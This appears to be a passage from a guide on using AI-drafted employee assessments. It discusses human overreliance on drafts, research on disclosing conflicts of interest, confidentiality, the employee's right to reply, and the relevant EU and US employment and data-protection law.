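Employers rely on the manager to catch whatever errors remain, but in some settings people hardly edit drafts. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for faults in generative AI and could have a tool draft their reports. They submitted 150 of the 160 tool-drafted reports without changing a word. One participant, comparing this with working alone, said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

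People who do edit may fix the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners corrected AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. One participant added a missing action by Rapunzel but still called her "the woman," as the draft had. Most editors also left some small errors of position. A manager might likewise correct R.'s job title but leave "several colleagues" unchanged.

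Drafts can influence the decisions people make after reading them. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI. They chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose equally across groups.

Medicine provides evidence on the other side. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

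The difference may come from what the reviewer knows. A doctor who was in the room can tell that a note is wrong. M. can likewise spot errors about R.'s results, but not about a handover between R. and P. that M. never saw. *For the record* adds that omissions are especially hard to spot, even for clinicians, because nothing on the page is wrong.

Paying people for accuracy may not help much. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested bonuses for the best performers among people checking AI-generated labels and found no meaningful effect. Participants with a favorable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, although over half of the participants skipped the questions about their views. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, overreliance on automated output seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

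The tool's builder could replace a single "approve" button with a screen that shows the three or four claims that matter most to the decision, each beside its original passage, and asks the manager to confirm, change or remove each one. The employer can also record how often managers change anything. Before concluding from a rate near zero that the drafts are excellent, the employer should plant a few errors in test drafts to see whether managers catch them.

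### Whether to tell the reader about an author's stake

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that naming an author's stake can backfire, though it seems the obvious way to let readers judge for themselves.

Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed its value, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Some estimators with the second kind of adviser saw this incentive disclosed in large type below the suggestion.

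| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, no note | Adviser gains from a high guess, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew the advisers had an interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have expected the estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, or may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

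The estimators who saw the note discounted the advice too little. Their estimates were about $4 further from the suggestions than the first group's, but the suggestions were nearly $8 higher, so they made up for only about half of the difference.

The jars held $18.16 on average, so the last group's average guess was almost exactly right. People tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice happened to offset this. The last group's errors were still larger because its guesses were more scattered.

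A second study, which had 261 participants and used the sale prices of houses, avoided this problem. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the adviser's interest. When Sunita Sah repeated the house study in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice when their interest was disclosed. There was little or no sign that disclosure made estimators discount the advice more or guess less accurately, but in the two studies combined it left them financially worse off.

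In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that most of these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying, for example by letting advisers know the true value almost exactly. It is seldom so clear whether a colleague is lying. P. may sincerely believe that R. is careless, and nobody could prove otherwise from the word "careless" alone.

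Readers may also feel obliged to follow advice once they know that the adviser benefits. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people chose it if the adviser's interest was not disclosed, and 81% if it was. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was much weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people chose in private. A manager who learns of P.'s application from a draft, and reads it alone, should feel little of this pressure.

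P. might still exaggerate more if the feedback form requires P. to declare the application first. The tool could instead find the application in HR's records, and the employer could tell all staff in general terms that it considers such interests.

A warning may also do little once a reader has seen the claim. Cain and Moore gave 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, such as a US population of 422 million, before asking for their own estimates. Warning the students that someone was trying to push their answers in a particular direction made no significant difference. Adding "P. has applied for the same post" after "R. is careless" will probably not undo "careless" either. The model has to replace "careless" with what P. saw before it mentions P.'s interest in the post.

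Giving readers something to compare also helps. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people put less weight on a biased adviser when they also heard from an unbiased one. But this seemed to work only if they saw both opinions at once, knew which was which, and could easily see that the biased advice was inaccurate. The draft should therefore put the result of checking the four tickets beside P.'s report of them.

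On balance, the draft should disclose a source's stake to the decision-makers when the source's claim could affect the decision and rests on the source's word. This applies to praise as well as criticism, and the wording should be neutral, such as "this colleague has applied for the same post." If the tickets confirm P.'s report, P.'s stake no longer matters and the draft can omit it.

### Confidentiality and reprisals

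The people filling the post will read the assessment, and R. probably will too. Telling R. that the critic is a rival for the post could identify P. and reveal that P. applied. Tools like Personio's, which limit a summary to what the viewer may see, don't solve this, because a manager with permission to read P.'s feedback could put its substance into the review and then share the review with R.

Readers can often tell who gave feedback even when the name is left out. If five colleagues gave feedback but only one took over R.'s tickets in March, anyone on the team will know that "a colleague who took over tickets in March" is P. An unusual expression can also identify the person who used it, so the version R. sees should paraphrase rather than quote. The builder could have the software warn the manager when a detail fits fewer than, say, three people.

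Reprisals are a greater danger for team members, whose shifts and ratings R. may decide, than for a rival.

R. has a strong competing claim. Nobody can answer "some people find you difficult," and it would be unfair to turn R. down over an accusation R. never had a chance to dispute.

Checking the claim often resolves the conflict. R. needs to know which four tickets the complaint was about, but not who made it. Once someone has checked the tickets, the draft can cite them without mentioning P. If a criticism depends entirely on one person's word and R. can't answer it without knowing who that person is, the manager should ask whether they agree to be identified. If they refuse, the criticism should normally stay out of the decision. Leaving it out will sometimes protect a bad leader, which is one more reason to seek other witnesses early.

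The employer can keep two versions, one for R. and one for the decision-makers that adds the relevant stakes. The statements about R. must be the same in both. The notes on stakes should record facts the employer could defend, such as "has applied for the same post", rather than claims like "is jealous of R.", because a court or a data request may force their disclosure.

### Weighing the testimony or laying it out

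If the tickets from March no longer exist and R. insists that every one had notes, the model could weigh the two accounts and write "R.'s handovers were generally sound." Or it could present both accounts and leave the judgment to M.

The best argument for having the model weigh testimony is that readers do it badly, as the estimators in the coin experiment did. A model can apply the same discount to every rival's testimony, and its builder can test this with paired files. Managers also have limited time, and one with 12 employees and five disputes about each would have 60 disputes to settle.

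The case for laying out the conflict is that a model can misjudge it, and a reader who sees only "generally sound" can't tell that anyone disagreed. M. must defend the result to R. and may know things that aren't in the file, such as that P. exaggerates about everyone or that R. had the same problem last year. Dellarocas takes this side and would leave all interpretation to people.

The model can use the records to settle a dispute where possible, but it should present both accounts if the records are inconclusive and the answer could change the decision. In R.'s file, only the dispute over handovers might need this treatment, since S.'s complaint goes to HR. The draft could read: "A colleague who has applied for the same post reports that four tickets lacked notes. R. reports that all had them. The tickets no longer exist."

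M. should write down a view before seeing any opinion from the model, for the same reason that managers should judge employees before reading their self-ratings. Disagreement then gives M. a reason to look again, and agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if M. had read the model's opinion first.

### Giving R. a chance to answer

R. should see the draft before M. signs it and before anyone fills the post. A reply that arrives after the decision has to persuade people who have already decided. To respond, R. needs the specific claims, the records behind them and a few days to look things up.

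R. might correct a fact, supply a missing document or dispute a judgment. The model should check the reply like any other document in the file, not simply rewrite the draft to match. A person should decide on each change and note the reason. If R. and M. still disagree, the final assessment sent to the people filling the post should include R.'s answer in R.'s own words.

R. has no reason to point out flattering errors. Suppose a draft contains ten errors of equal size, five in R.'s favor and five against. If R. has four of the harmful ones corrected and doesn't mention the others, six errors remain, and five of them favor R. The draft is now more accurate but biased. Someone else must check the favorable statements as carefully as R. checks the unfavorable ones. P. and the other candidates should get the same chance to answer their own assessments, or the post could go to whoever had the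 opportunity to object.

### What the law requires

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling, so a tool that drafts assessments would probably not qualify.

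The duties for these systems do not apply yet because the EU postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

From December 2027, employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers and their representatives before using it. They must also inform the people it helps make decisions about. Builders must design their tools so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act generally covers systems already on the market by then only once their design changes significantly, so these duties may not apply to some older tools for a while.

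Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. R. probably can't rely on it before December 2027, because the right depends on a system being high-risk and the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed. Article 86 itself is outside the postponed part of the Act, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as sections 1 to 3 of the third chapter.

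The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018 and already gives R. several rights:

| Right | What it means for an assessment |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 5) | The employer must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate personal data |
| Access (Article 15) | R. can ask for a copy of the data and available information about its source |
| Rectification (Article 16) | R. can have errors corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement |
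| Human review (Article 22) | When an employer may make a significant decision by automated means alone, R. can usually demand human intervention, give a view and contest the result |

These rights cover opinions as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. This gives employers a legal reason to attribute claims, because "A colleague reports that R. is careless" can be an accurate record even if the colleague is wrong.

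The right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so an employer may be able to withhold P.'s name. But the employer has to weigh each case and can't promise reviewers that R. will never find out who they are.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and a manager's signature may not be enough to avoid it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit agency's automated score was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less clear whether this reasoning extends to a written draft. If managers sign almost every draft unread, their employer would have a weak argument that a person made the decision.

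The United States has no comparable federal law, but several state and local rules are in force:

- In Illinois, since January 1, 2026, employers must tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal. They may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect.
- In California, regulations in force since October 1, 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems that make or assist such decisions. Employers must keep the related records for four years.
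- In New York City, employers need an independent bias audit before using certain tools for hiring or promotion. The rule covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and weigh heavily in the decision, so a plain draft may fall outside it.

Starting January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations will impose additional duties, such as notice and access, on businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant employment decisions. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect, so employers there should check its current status.

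Older laws on personnel records may help R. more. California and Illinois let employees inspect much of their personnel file. In Illinois, an employee who disagrees with something in the file and can't get the employer to change it can write a reply. The employer must attach the reply to the disputed record and include it whenever sharing that record with someone else.

### Before signing

The person who signs the assessment should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

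- Have I read the original passages behind the claims that matter most?
- Do the figures match the records?
- Can a reader tell whose opinion each judgment is, and whether that person saw the events?
- Did favorable claims get the same scrutiny as critical ones?
- Does the draft mention important gaps and unresolved disputes?
- Have serious complaints gone to HR instead of into the text?
- Does the version for the employee protect confidential sources?
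- Has the employee had a chance to answer, and will the decision-makers see the reply?
- If I have a stake in the result, has someone without one reviewed the assessment?
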